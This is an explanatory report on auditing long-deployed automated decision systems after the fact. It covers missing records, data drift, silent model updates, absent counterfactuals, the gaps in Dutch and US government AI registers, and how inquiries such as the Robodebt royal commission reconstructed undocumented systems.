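# Retrospective auditing of AI systems that have been deployed for years

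## What a retrospective audit needs and what is lost over time

A retrospective audit examines how an automated system behaved over a past period, using records, re-runs of old decisions or what later happened to the people concerned. Public authorities and companies use such systems to select benefit claims for investigation, set credit limits, shortlist job applicants and, more recently, answer questions in plain language. Many stay in service for years. A court, an audit office, a researcher or the organisation that ran the system may then want to know what it did in that time, whom it affected and whether it helped.

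The word "audit" has both a strict and a loose meaning in the field. Birhane and colleagues reserve it for an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for analysing DNA evidence, adopts their definition. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four British regulators use the word for almost any assessment of an algorithmic system, including one by the operator's own staff. The loose meaning is more practical for past behaviour because the operator often holds most of the evidence. But the auditor still needs stated expectations, because someone who doesn't know what a system was supposed to do can describe it but can't find fault with it.

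Testers who work before release choose their own inputs, repeat a trial when the result looks odd, and study a system that has not yet affected anyone. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use. They define live monitoring as any measurement made after a system has gone into at least partial operation. Monitors can still add a field to a log, survey users or set aside a random sample of cases for checking. A retrospective auditor arrives after the period has ended and usually cannot take measurements that nobody took at the time, so the audit depends heavily on what testers and monitors happened to keep.

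### Four questions and the records behind them

Suppose a benefits office scores each claim for the likelihood of overpayment and sends high-scoring claims to an investigator. An auditor can ask four questions: whether the office used the system lawfully and as it had described, whether the system computed what its designers intended, whether it treated groups differently, and whether it changed outcomes. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The office might have a sound legal basis and a correctly calculated score, and still send investigators mostly to one group or recover no more money than random checks would have.

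According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, national audit offices usually treat audits of AI systems as special cases of compliance audit or performance audit. These correspond roughly to the questions about lawful use and about outcomes. Each question requires its own set of records.

| Question | Version | Inputs as seen at the time | Output as shown | Human decision | Later outcome | Also needed |
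|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use, as described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Legal basis, published description, approvals |
| Intended computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only to check accuracy | Specification, settings |
| Group differences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to compare error rates | Group membership of everyone scored |
| Changed outcomes | Yes | To match similar people | Yes | Yes | Yes | People whom the system did not affect, for comparison |

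To assess whether the use was lawful, the auditor compares what the office announced with what it did. A public register entry may supply the announcement. The conduct is harder to establish, because working practice departs from the manual. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) set out stage by stage what an organisation should record about automated decisions. They insist on records of what actually occurs, because planned workflows are a poor guide to it. Published code is a poor guide too. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the recommendation code that the social network had released, but could not tell which parts were active in production or with what settings. If the benefits office promised that a caseworker would weigh every flag, the auditor needs evidence of how often caseworkers overrode the score and how long they spent on each file.

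To check the computation, an auditor would ideally run the old version of the system on the old inputs. A claimant's file today may contain a corrected income figure, a new address, or perhaps the result of the investigation that the score triggered. Running the system on that file produces a score that nobody ever received. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) states that, for search systems, a result describes a past system only if the data, the model and any accumulated state were all available at the moment in question. This condition applies to other AI systems too. The old settings are just as important, because a score of 0.62 leads to an investigation when the cut-off is 0.6 but does not when it is 0.7. This is why the design in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) stores the threshold and the final routing of each case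 with the model's probabilities.

The data an auditor needs to check for group differences depends on the measure. To compare how often the office flagged men and women, the auditor needs only the flags and the sex of everyone scored, including people who were not flagged. To compare how often it wrongly flagged honest men and honest women, the auditor also needs outcome data showing who was honest. Cobbe and colleagues note that a system cannot in practice give two groups equal rates of false alarms and also have each score mean the same thing for both (the conflict arises when the predicted event is more common in one group). An auditor should therefore also look for a record of which standard the operator adopted. The auditor should compare caseworkers' decisions as well, because caseworkers may follow the score for some claimants and ignore it for others, which leads to unequal treatment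 even when the score is even-handed.

Whether the system changed outcomes depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people if the office had not used the system or the system had decided otherwise. The output as shown to caseworkers matters because even an accurate score cannot have altered a decision if no caseworker opened it.

Even when all these records exist, they are seldom stored together. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: machine-learning software logs the model's output, a separate rules engine logs which rule fired, monitoring tools log the health of the servers, and the governance requirements sit in documents elsewhere. Nothing requires the operator to link these to a single decision. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 logging formats, found none that covered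 all four layers, and proposes a single record per decision with the inputs, the logic applied, the confidence, any human override and the time. Without such a record, an auditor has to match log entries by timestamp years later, which only works if every log survived.

Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations keep the inputs to a decision and its result, but less often keep the step that connects them: who applied which rule, to what material and with what limits. This is often the worst gap in the record. Staff can write down the reasons afterwards, and may get them right, but a reader cannot tell such an account from a rationalisation.

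### Missing documentation

The most obvious obstacle is that the documents and logs never existed or no longer exist. Without a description to compare the conduct against, the auditor cannot determine whether the system was used lawfully, and it is harder to determine whether it performed the intended computation.

Some gaps come from concealment, and others from what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system do not think to record things that a later reviewer will want. In the survey reported in *Accountability Capture* (2025), 87 of 100 practitioners said that their organisation automatically records information about its system. But when respondents described the records kept while systems were being built, only eight mentioned upgrade history and one mentioned data sources. These were optional free-text answers, so the true figures are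 probably higher. At least 19% of the organisations had added record-keeping to systems already in use, so the added records do not cover those systems' early period of use.

Missing records can also make the other questions harder to answer. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, used five years of data from a public employment agency, with about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Gender was missing from 24% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%. The agency had no record of which candidates the search had excluded, no reasons for individual shortlisting decisions and no systematic information on what happened after it sent a shortlist to the employer. Galdón-Clavell could still compare shortlisting rates among the candidates who appeared in the data, but an auditor cannot use such data to study people who never surfaced in a search.

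### Drifted data

Over several years, the population that a system scores changes, and so does the meaning of the facts it uses to score them. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, defines two kinds of drift in terms of the inputs, X, and the outcome that the system predicts, Y. In the benefits office, X is the information on a claim and Y is whether the office overpaid. Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Since P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), either one changes the overall mix of cases and outcomes.

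Usage elsewhere is looser, so anyone reading old monitoring reports should check how each one defines its terms. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X, Y). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for a change in P(X), and "pure covariate drift" when P(Y|X) stays fixed.

In the benefits office, a rise in self-employed claimants is data drift. If parliament raises the earnings limit, so that an income pattern that used to signal overpayment no longer does, that is concept drift. Data drift alone can greatly change a system's error rate. Suppose one unchanged version of the system wrongly flags 5% of employees and 30% of the self-employed. If the self-employed share of claimants grows from one in five to three in five, the overall rate of false alarms rises from 10% to 20%.

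Drift most directly keeps an auditor from answering the question about group differences. An auditor who has lost the old inputs and tests the system on this year's claimants learns only how it would treat this year's groups. A disparity from five years ago may have vanished, and one found today may be new. Pooling all the years has a similar effect because it averages over populations that never existed at the same time. Drift also complicates any check on accuracy. An auditor can detect a change in P(X) from stored inputs alone, but detecting a change in P(Y|X) requires outcomes. Rao and colleagues found, in the literature and in workshops with practitioners, that outcomes often arrive late, are expensive to collect or never arrive.

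### Silent updates

A silent update changes how a deployed system behaves without the operator or supplier publicly tying the change to a named version and date. It may be a retrained model, a new threshold or a repaired data feed. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum observes that some machine-learning models are retrained every week or even every day, and that afterwards nobody can assume earlier performance figures still hold. When a provider runs a language model on its own servers, the customer may not know that anything has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit result remains true of the model it names.

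Silent updates block the question of whether the system computed what its designers intended, because there is no longer one system to put the question to. The benefits office can show how. Suppose it scored 10,000 claims in a year, all from people entitled to every penny, so that each flag is a false alarm. Version 1 scored 8,000 of them and flagged 10%, which is 800 people. Version 2 scored the other 2,000 and flagged 40%, which is another 800. If nobody recorded the version, the auditor counts 1,600 false alarms in 10,000 cases:

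(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 16%

Neither version had a 16% rate. The figure makes version 1 look worse than it was and version 2, which is presumably still running, look far better than it was. The auditor can't recover the two rates from this figure, because two versions with equal caseloads and rates of 12% and 20% would also give 16%, as would a single version that never changed.

The mixture can also produce a difference between groups that neither version produces alone. Suppose half the claimants live in the north and half in the south, and the office introduces version 2 mainly in the south, where it scores 1,500 claims, compared with 500 in the north. Northerners then receive 650 false alarms among 5,000 people, or 13%, and southerners receive 950, or 19%, even though each version treats north and south alike. The gap is a valid finding because southerners did fare worse, but it was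 caused by the rollout, so an auditor won't find the cause in the formula.

Plotting false alarms by month might reveal the switch between versions, but it might also mislead, because an influx of self-employed claimants makes the rate jump too. An auditor can tell the two causes apart with a dated list of versions and where each one ran. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article on government use of AI, recommends a change log so that courts and auditors can relate a system's current behaviour to its past documentation.

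### Missing counterfactuals

Better record-keeping would solve many of the problems described so far, but records cannot show what would have happened without the system, so they cannot establish how it affected outcomes. The office may have complete logs showing that investigators recovered a large sum from flagged claimants, but those logs do not show how much the same investigators would have recovered using their own judgement.

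The system's use also affects which facts people learn. An office that investigates only flagged claims learns the truth about those claims and little about the rest, a problem statisticians call selective labels. This also makes it hard to compare error rates between groups, because error rates require outcomes for both flagged and unflagged people. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the same problem at software companies that use offline tests to decide which changes to a language-model product go live. Such a company observes real-world effects only for the changes it still sends to a live experiment, and the tests can lose their predictive value without anyone noticing. The paper proposes sending a random fraction of the other changes to an experiment too. A benefits office could similarly investigate a small random sample of unflagged claims, but it has to do so while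 the system is running. An auditor who arrives later can use such a sample only if the office collected one, and otherwise needs a comparable group that the rollout happened to leave unaffected.

### Why old systems go unexamined

Unclear ownership is probably part of the explanation. The people who develop a machine-learning model are almost never responsible for the decisions it feeds, according to the UK's National Audit Office, and public bodies that buy a model may not understand how to maintain it. After years of staff turnover, it may be nobody's job to check whether the model works. Documentation does not fill the gap. *Access Denied* (2025) reports low uptake of standard model documentation, and describes government agencies that promote transparency but fail to document their own algorithms.

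Outsiders have to know that a system exists before they can examine it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) recounts how those who do know have often had to file records requests or send the system test queries. The people affected are badly placed to report a harm, because each sees only their own letter or refusal, and a harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case. Inside the organisation, long-term tracking costs money and a working system attracts little attention. The National Audit Office and five foreign counterparts now publish a catalogue for auditing AI in government that covers evaluation before deployment, change control and live operation. An office that follows it from the start will have records to show a later auditor, but following it now cannot recover missing logs for a system that has already run for ten years.

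## Government registers and inventories as evidence

A register or inventory is a structured list, usually public, in which a government describes the algorithms or AI systems it uses. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, trace some of the first municipal registers to Amsterdam and Helsinki in 2020 and cite a count of 69 active public repositories worldwide by 2024. A register can show an auditor that a system exists and what its operator said about it at the time.

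### What an entry contains and who writes it

Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies can list their algorithms in the Dutch Algorithm Register, where each entry has a short description and a few fixed fields. One entry covers a system from the supplier Actonomy that makes recommendations to recruiters. The entry categorises the system as high-risk AI and gives 7 April 2026 as the date of the last change. The "Impact assessment" field reads "Field not filled in." An auditor can conclude that a public body had described the system by that date and regarded it as high-risk. The blank field is harder to interpret, because the assessment may not exist or may not have been entered.

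The US federal inventory, run by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is more detailed. Its 2025 version had 36 fields, which covered the name of each use of AI, the bureau responsible, the stage of development, the problem it addresses, its outputs, the vendor, the date it became operational and the data behind it. For deployed uses they classed as "high-impact", agencies also had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals.

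In both countries the organisation that uses a system normally writes its entry. Its staff decide whether the system counts as AI, which risk category it belongs to and how much to say about it. The Dutch government's internal audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, checked 37 entries from ten national organisations. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the administrative fields were almost always in order, but the substantive answers mostly did not follow the register's own publication standard. The impact-assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries. When asked for the considerations behind a system, organisations listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

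Some of those fields are probably blank because the documents don't exist. In a parallel study, the audit service asked eight organisations, including the tax authority, to show that they managed an algorithm properly. Only three could largely substantiate that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose.

Even a complete entry leaves out most of what an auditor needs to know about a past decision. Das and colleagues list every field in the US releases of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and none records a version number, a cut-off score, the number of people affected or an error rate. If the benefits office from the previous section had an entry, readers could learn that its system scores claims for overpayment, that it uses income data and perhaps that a caseworker looks at each flag, but not that a second version,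 with four times the rate of false alarms, had replaced the first in the south. A register entry is therefore useful mainly for judging whether a system was used lawfully.

### Systems that never reach a register

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (October 2024) surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The Algorithm Register contained only 5% of them, or about 22.

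That 5% does not show how often organisations broke the rules, because they only had to register systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. The 433 also include 167 experimental systems and 141 that the organisations had stopped using. If those groups don't overlap, about 125 systems were in regular use, and the register covered fewer than one in five of them, even if every registered system was in regular use. The total of 433 is self-reported and may be too low, since an organisation can easily forget a system that came inside a software package it bought.

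The organisations also assess the risk of their own systems, and they classed most of them as minimal risk. The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that they have an incentive to do so, because minimal-risk systems don't have to meet all the requirements. Much can depend on this judgement. California's state agencies at first reported no high-risk automated systems for the state's inventory, and later reported six. The totals don't show whether these were new systems or old ones that the agencies had previously read the definition to exclude.

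The Dutch register has grown quickly since the Court's survey. A government letter to parliament, published in the state's official document collection (Officiële bekendmakingen), gives 675 entries on 1 January 2025. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026. Of the June 2026 entries, 41 concern high-risk AI systems, 653 concern what the register calls "impactful" algorithms, and 757 fall into neither category.

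These counts cannot be used to calculate a new coverage rate. That would require a count of all the systems in use, and the register includes municipalities and water authorities that the Court did not survey. By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined, but many had published nothing. Amsterdam had 69 descriptions in the register, while Maastricht and Zwolle, both sizeable cities, had joined but published none. Their lack of entries is not good evidence that they use no algorithms.

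In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) rates progress on registering algorithms as insufficient, as it had the previous summer. It says the public can consult only a selection of the algorithms in use because registration is barely mandatory or not mandatory at all. It wants the government to quickly require public bodies to register their algorithms.

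Registers are particularly weak on purchased software. Five of the ten organisations the audit service examined had no process for registering algorithms they had purchased, and two of them called this a blind spot. Gemeente.nu also reports that organisations are not always sure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so each may leave it to the other.

A government agency can use an algorithm for years without entering it in the register. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which carries a news agency report of 5 December, the Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, had still not registered an algorithm it has used since 2022. The algorithm picks out parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them personal help. Under a finance ministry plan, also in Officiële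 bekendmakingen, the tax and customs authorities were to register their qualifying algorithms in 2025 and the benefits agency in 2026. An auditor who relied on the register for a full list of the agency's algorithms would have missed this one for about four years.

Existing entries can also be wrong. Das and colleagues note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 agency inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. They also cite research which found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published their required inventories. The federal total rose from 157 in researchers' 2020 census to 3,611 entries in the 2025 release. Some of that growth must reflect better reporting, so the series is a poor measure of how fast the government adopted AI.

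### Fields that nobody asked for and fields left blank

Comparing registers across countries helps to separate flaws in their design from failures to fill them in. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and international collections. They mapped each source's columns onto 23 common fields, such as the responsible organisation, the stage of development, the legal basis and the means of appeal. They call a gap a structural omission if the register has no such field, and a reporting omission if the field exists but an organisation left it empty.

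An entry may not mention an appeal procedure because the form had no question about appeals, in which case the omission is not evidence that the agency lacks one. If the form did include the question, the auditor can ask the agency to explain the omission.

Das and Guha found that structural omissions are most common in the areas that matter for accountability. Every source gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, and nearly all gave the type of technology. But only the US inventory had a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and US inventories covered risks, only the French and Dutch ones covered the legal basis, and only the French and US ones covered external evaluation. An auditor checking whether an office used a system lawfully will therefore seldom find even the claimed legal basis in a national register.

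Reporting omissions are a larger problem in registers with more fields. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but their average completion rate was 54.9%. Argentina's had five fields and Singapore's had eight, and both were 100% complete. US entries still contain more information, even though the US would rank last by completion rate. They have between 11 and 12 completed fields on average, more than twice as many as Argentina's.

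The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the template British public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. Das and Guha counted 133 UK records in mid-2026, with almost every available field complete. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection that draws on many countries, contained 135 UK records, but they could confirm only six systems in both. If those six are the only duplicates, the two lists together contain 262 different systems, and a reader of either one alone would miss about half.

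Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The researchers counted a match only when the identifying details clearly pointed to the same system, so they may have missed systems that two organisations describe under different names. The lists also have different rules about what to include. Still, strict matching can't entirely explain the low British figure, because the same procedure found far more overlap in Norway, where 48 of the 65 systems in the European collection also appeared in the national inventory.

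A retrospective auditor should also check how registers treat retired systems. Among the records that gave a stage of development, Das and Guha found that 49.5% described operational systems and only 6.5% described retired ones. In the Court of Audit's survey, by contrast, organisations had already stopped using 141 of 433 systems, or about a third. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that many systems have no register entry once they are switched off, although courts and researchers often ask about these systems later.

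### Following the same system through three US releases

A government inventory published every year can show an auditor how a system changed only if the system's entries can be linked from one year to the next. Das, Vashistha and colleagues tried to follow systems through the three federal releases from 2023 to 2025. They found that OMB had changed the form each time and that nothing reliably connected an entry to its predecessor.

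| Release | Entries | Fields | Identifier | Dates requested | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Yes | None | None |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | None | Start of project, start of acquisition or development, implementation, retirement | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | Yes, but 704 entries lack one | Start of operation | High-impact; presumed high-impact but not; not high-impact |

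The 2023 and 2025 identifiers also had different formats, so the researchers could not use them to link any entries. Instead, they compared names and descriptions, and only within the same agency.

They began by linking entries with identical titles, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and the term "AI". If several entries shared a title, they used the bureau's name to tell the entries apart. They also linked pairs of long titles when one began with the whole of the other, as happens when an agency adds a nickname in brackets. These simple rules produced 1,162 links between 2024 and 2025.

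For the remaining entries, the researchers gave every possible pair a similarity score between 0 and 1:

S = (0.72 × title similarity) + (0.20 × description similarity) + (0.08 × bureau similarity)

The title had the most weight in the score because agencies often rewrite descriptions from scratch. The Hungarian algorithm then chose the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each entry at most once. If a pair scored at least 0.48 and the two titles or descriptions were similar enough, the first author read both entries and accepted the match, rejected it or marked it uncertain.

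A human reviewer had to check the matches because good and bad ones can have nearly the same score. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" from 2024 and "Taxpayer 90" from 2025 as the same system, with a score of 0.51 and no overlap in their descriptions, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. Of 186 candidate pairs between 2024 and 2025, the reviewer accepted 170, which brought the total to 1,332.

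The other years were harder to connect. The researchers found 254 matches between 2023 and 2024, 227 between 2023 and 2025, and 150 systems they could follow through all three releases. They could trace 62% of the 2024 entries into the following year, but only about one in five of the 2023 entries through both later releases. They did not assume that the unmatched systems had been discontinued, because an agency may have renamed a system, merged it with another or moved it to a different bureau.

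No list of true matches exists to test the links against, and one person made the review decisions. The 150 systems that appear in all three releases allow a partial check. When the researchers matched 2023 directly with 2025, the result agreed with matching through 2024 in 143 cases, conflicted with it in one and was missing in six. This suggests few false links, though both methods rely on similar titles and would tend to produce the same errors. The check gives little indication of how many true links the researchers missed.

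#### Reclassified systems

In the 2024 release, 272 of the matched uses were classified as AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. New OMB guidance then merged the rights and safety categories into one "high-impact" category. Although the new category's definition was much the same, 44 of the 272 uses, about one in six, did not move into it.

Agencies labelled 16 of those 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", a status that requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 directly to "not high-impact", which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of them. Either way, the agency no longer had to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. An auditor who read only the 2025 entry would see nothing on these subjects and might not realise that a year earlier the agency had classed the same system as affecting rights or safety.

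The written justifications were often unhelpful too. Across the whole 2025 release, 109 entries with the "presumed" label included a justification, but the researchers found only 69 different texts among them. All 32 from the Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restates the official definition. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint. The department described its outputs in identical words in both years but dropped it from the rights-impacting category.

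Some reclassifications may well have been correct. An agency could have reviewed a system and found that staff never based a decision on it. But agencies also disagreed about the same tool. PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, has two entries in the 2025 release. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, though both entries list recidivism scores as the output. An auditor should treat the category as the agency's opinion when it wrote the entry, and look for the reasoning elsewhere.

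#### Answers that appeared and disappeared

To see whether agencies became more or less open about the same systems, the researchers compared an answer only if the agency had to give it in both 2024 and 2025. This excluded blanks caused by a change in the rules. It left 548 matched uses for the question about how the agency had procured or developed the system, 485 for the question about personal data, and only 26 for the question about impact assessments.

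For four of these questions, one agency accounted for 89% of the answers that were missing in 2024 but present in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of those that were present in 2024 but missing in 2025. The detailed counts suggest that the first is the Department of Justice and the second is the Department of Veterans Affairs. For instance, Justice left the personal data question blank for every entry that required an answer in 2024 and for none in 2025. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all its entries in 2024 but left it blank for all 159 in 2025.

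When the entries for almost every system in a department change in the same way in the same year, it is more likely that somebody changed how the department completed the form than that the systems themselves changed. An auditor who sees a new answer or a new gap should therefore check whether the agency's other entries changed at the same time before drawing any conclusion about the system.

Later inventory entries can omit useful information that earlier ones included. The 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, a patient score used by Veterans Affairs, lists medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and other data behind the score. It also names race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as model inputs. The 2025 entry leaves blank the questions about the data, demographic variables and personal information. Anyone checking whether the score treated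 groups differently would want the 2024 entry, but might not know to look for it.

Blanks may also be temporary. After a deadline in April 2026, Veterans Affairs completed its risk management answers for most uses and moved the rest into categories that don't require them. The researchers could not tell from the combined file they used whether a missing answer was overdue or would never be required.

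Changes to the form removed more information. In 2024, agencies had to state whether documentation was available for review and whether a high-risk system could act without direct human involvement. Only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation. OMB dropped both questions in 2025. It also moved common commercial tools into a separate file, where 37 of 45 agencies reported using Microsoft Copilot, with no details of what they used it for. OMB also removed the retirement date, so an auditor can't tell from the latest release when a system stopped affecting people.

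Auditors should save and compare every release of a register or inventory. Das and colleagues call this work "re-stitching" and argue that the government should do it, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes. Elsewhere, auditors may have no earlier versions to compare. Das and colleagues cite a study of two German register platforms that neither keep earlier versions of an entry nor publish any requirement to update it.

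### Using a description to investigate behaviour

Registers are most useful at the start of an audit, when a single inventory entry is enough for a journalist or claimant to begin requesting records. The entry lists a responsible body to send the request to. It also establishes a latest possible starting date, because a system in the 2023 release must have been in use, or at least planned, by then. The US inventory form had a field for contract numbers in 2024 and one for the vendor's name in 2025, so an auditor with both releases may be able to find the contract and the company behind it. The 2025 form also has a field for a link to the privacy assessment.

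In the Netherlands, it is unclear who should register a bought-in algorithm, so the owner named in the register may know little about how it works. One organisation in the Auditdienst Rijk's review dealt with this by assigning responsibility for each algorithm separately, which took more effort but made it clearer whom to ask.

A more basic criticism is that registers record how agencies describe their systems, not how the systems behave. An agency can change the description without changing the system, or the reverse. For example, Homeland Security's 2024 entry for its Hurricane Score, which could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person, named false positives and bias as sources of error and listed country of origin among the demographic variables. The 2025 entry mentioned only false positives and omitted country of origin. It also replaced an established route for contesting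 a result with a statement that the law precluded appeals. The department didn't explain these changes, and it retired the score in July 2026. If a court later needed to determine whether the score ever depended on country of origin, it would find conflicting entries and couldn't tell from them whether the department had changed the model or only the text.

Human oversight is especially difficult to judge from an entry. Das and colleagues found that agencies often named the person who could review or correct an output, but seldom explained how that person weighed the output against other evidence. In 2025, only 18.1% of the entries required to report on operator training described it as established. The 2024 entry for Nediser, a radiology system at Veterans Affairs, compares the software to a junior doctor whose draft reports are reviewed by a senior radiologist. The 2025 entry states only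 that there is always a human in the loop. An auditor could not learn from either entry how often the radiologist changed a draft.

An inaccurate or incomplete description can still be useful if it contains a testable claim. One Homeland Security entry states that the results of a search tool "cannot be utilized as a determining factor for any enforcement action." An auditor with access to case files could look for enforcement actions that followed a match without any other evidence. The entry alone doesn't show what officers did, but it gives the auditor a standard to judge them against, and officials can't easily deny having set it.

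Other problems fall outside the information a register normally collects. The Dutch benefits agency's unregistered algorithm was meant to help parents, and more than 1,800 had accepted the offer of support by June 2024. An accurate entry would have described a helpful service. In May 2025, however, the Court of Audit reported serious shortcomings. According to Dagblad010, the staff who guided the parents kept notes of their conversations, and colleagues responsible for detecting abuse could read them. The Court was concerned that the agency could use what parents had confided for supervision or fraud investigations. The Court could identify that risk only by examining how the agency handled the information. Its 2022 audit of nine government algorithms had similarly gone beyond published descriptions.

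## How audit offices, inquiries and courts reconstruct undocumented systems

An investigator needs material that an agency has not published to check what the agency has written in a register. Audit offices, official inquiries and courts can often force the agency to provide it. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that raised automated debts against welfare recipients, issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, according to The Standard, an Australian newspaper. The New Daily (2023) reported 115 witnesses and 303 hours of hearings. Even with these resources, which few investigators have, the commission had to infer much of what had happened.

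### What sets off an investigation

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues collected 61 cases from Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America in which an automated system was paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and government documents, and recorded the factors behind each decision, often several per case. Doubts within government about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24, legal action in 19 and a critical official review in 12. Almost all the cases with an official review also had critical media coverage.

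These figures describe why systems ended, which may differ from why anyone investigated them, and they don't establish whether the coverage or the review came first. Nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints. But the pattern suggests that official scrutiny seldom comes without outside pressure.

Two of the best-documented American cases began with a request for an official investigation. In Los Angeles, a community group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, published a critical report on predictive policing in May 2018 and asked the police inspector general for a review (MuckRock, *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*). In Michigan, a legal advice project noticed in 2014 that many more of its clients faced accusations of unemployment fraud. Its staff learned from the clients' appeals that the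 state had introduced a new computer system. They then found in federal statistics that the state had established more than five times its usual number of fraud cases that year. Gerdes (2016), *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, reproduces the memo in which they asked the US Department of Labor to investigate.

A scandal can also lead inspectors to look at other agencies. After the Dutch scandals over childcare benefits and student grants, the government began a wider study of its algorithms. For that study, justice ministry inspectors examined the risk assessments that the probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year. They criticised the service for relying on error-ridden algorithms. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the service's director called the findings "very confrontational" and accepted that much needed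 to change.

### Evidence that can replace missing documentation

When an agency has no adequate description of its system, investigators have to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | How staff used the system in practice | People forget, and some have reason to defend themselves |
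| Contracts | What the agency ordered and who had to maintain it | The supplier may have delivered something different |
| Emails and briefings | Who knew what, and when | Staff may have settled the matter in a meeting |
| Source code | The rules the program could apply | The settings and data in live use may have differed |
| Change tickets (requests to alter software) | When someone asked for a change and who approved it | The change may have failed or had side effects |
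| Court disclosure | Internal papers that neither side would have published | It covers only the issues in dispute |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Official documents, without a lawsuit | Exemptions apply, and requesters must know what to ask for |

The Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported with averaged figures from the tax office, and wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says direct evidence of what had happened was "so lacking" that it had to refer at length to emails, briefs and other documents to justify its conclusions. It also published a separate report by the consultancy Deloitte on the scheme's use of data and automation.

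Papers like these are good evidence of what an official received and when, but poorer evidence of what the official understood. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving legal advice from 2014 out of the reply to the Ombudsman's first request. An investigator can check an omission like that by comparing the reply with the department's files. The Commission thought reasonable doubt would remain about another official's involvement and state of mind, and did not refer him for prosecution.

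The omission also illustrates a risk for auditors who rely on the documents an agency sends them. The agency decides what is relevant, and an incomplete reply can look complete. Auditors can reduce this risk by requesting the same material from several sources, such as the legal department, the supplier and the finance ministry.

Freedom-of-information requests give the agency even more control over what it discloses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's own report reached the public through such a request, with material withheld as "Not Relevant". In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag risky requests for advance benefit payments. The department redacted details in 17 fields of the model's public transparency record, including how much data the model uses, how the department collects it and who else receives it. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of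 DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department cites the exemption for preventing crime and believes the details could help fraudsters. Someone who is refused a document under the Freedom of Information Act can challenge the exemption, but the transparency record has no equivalent complaints procedure.

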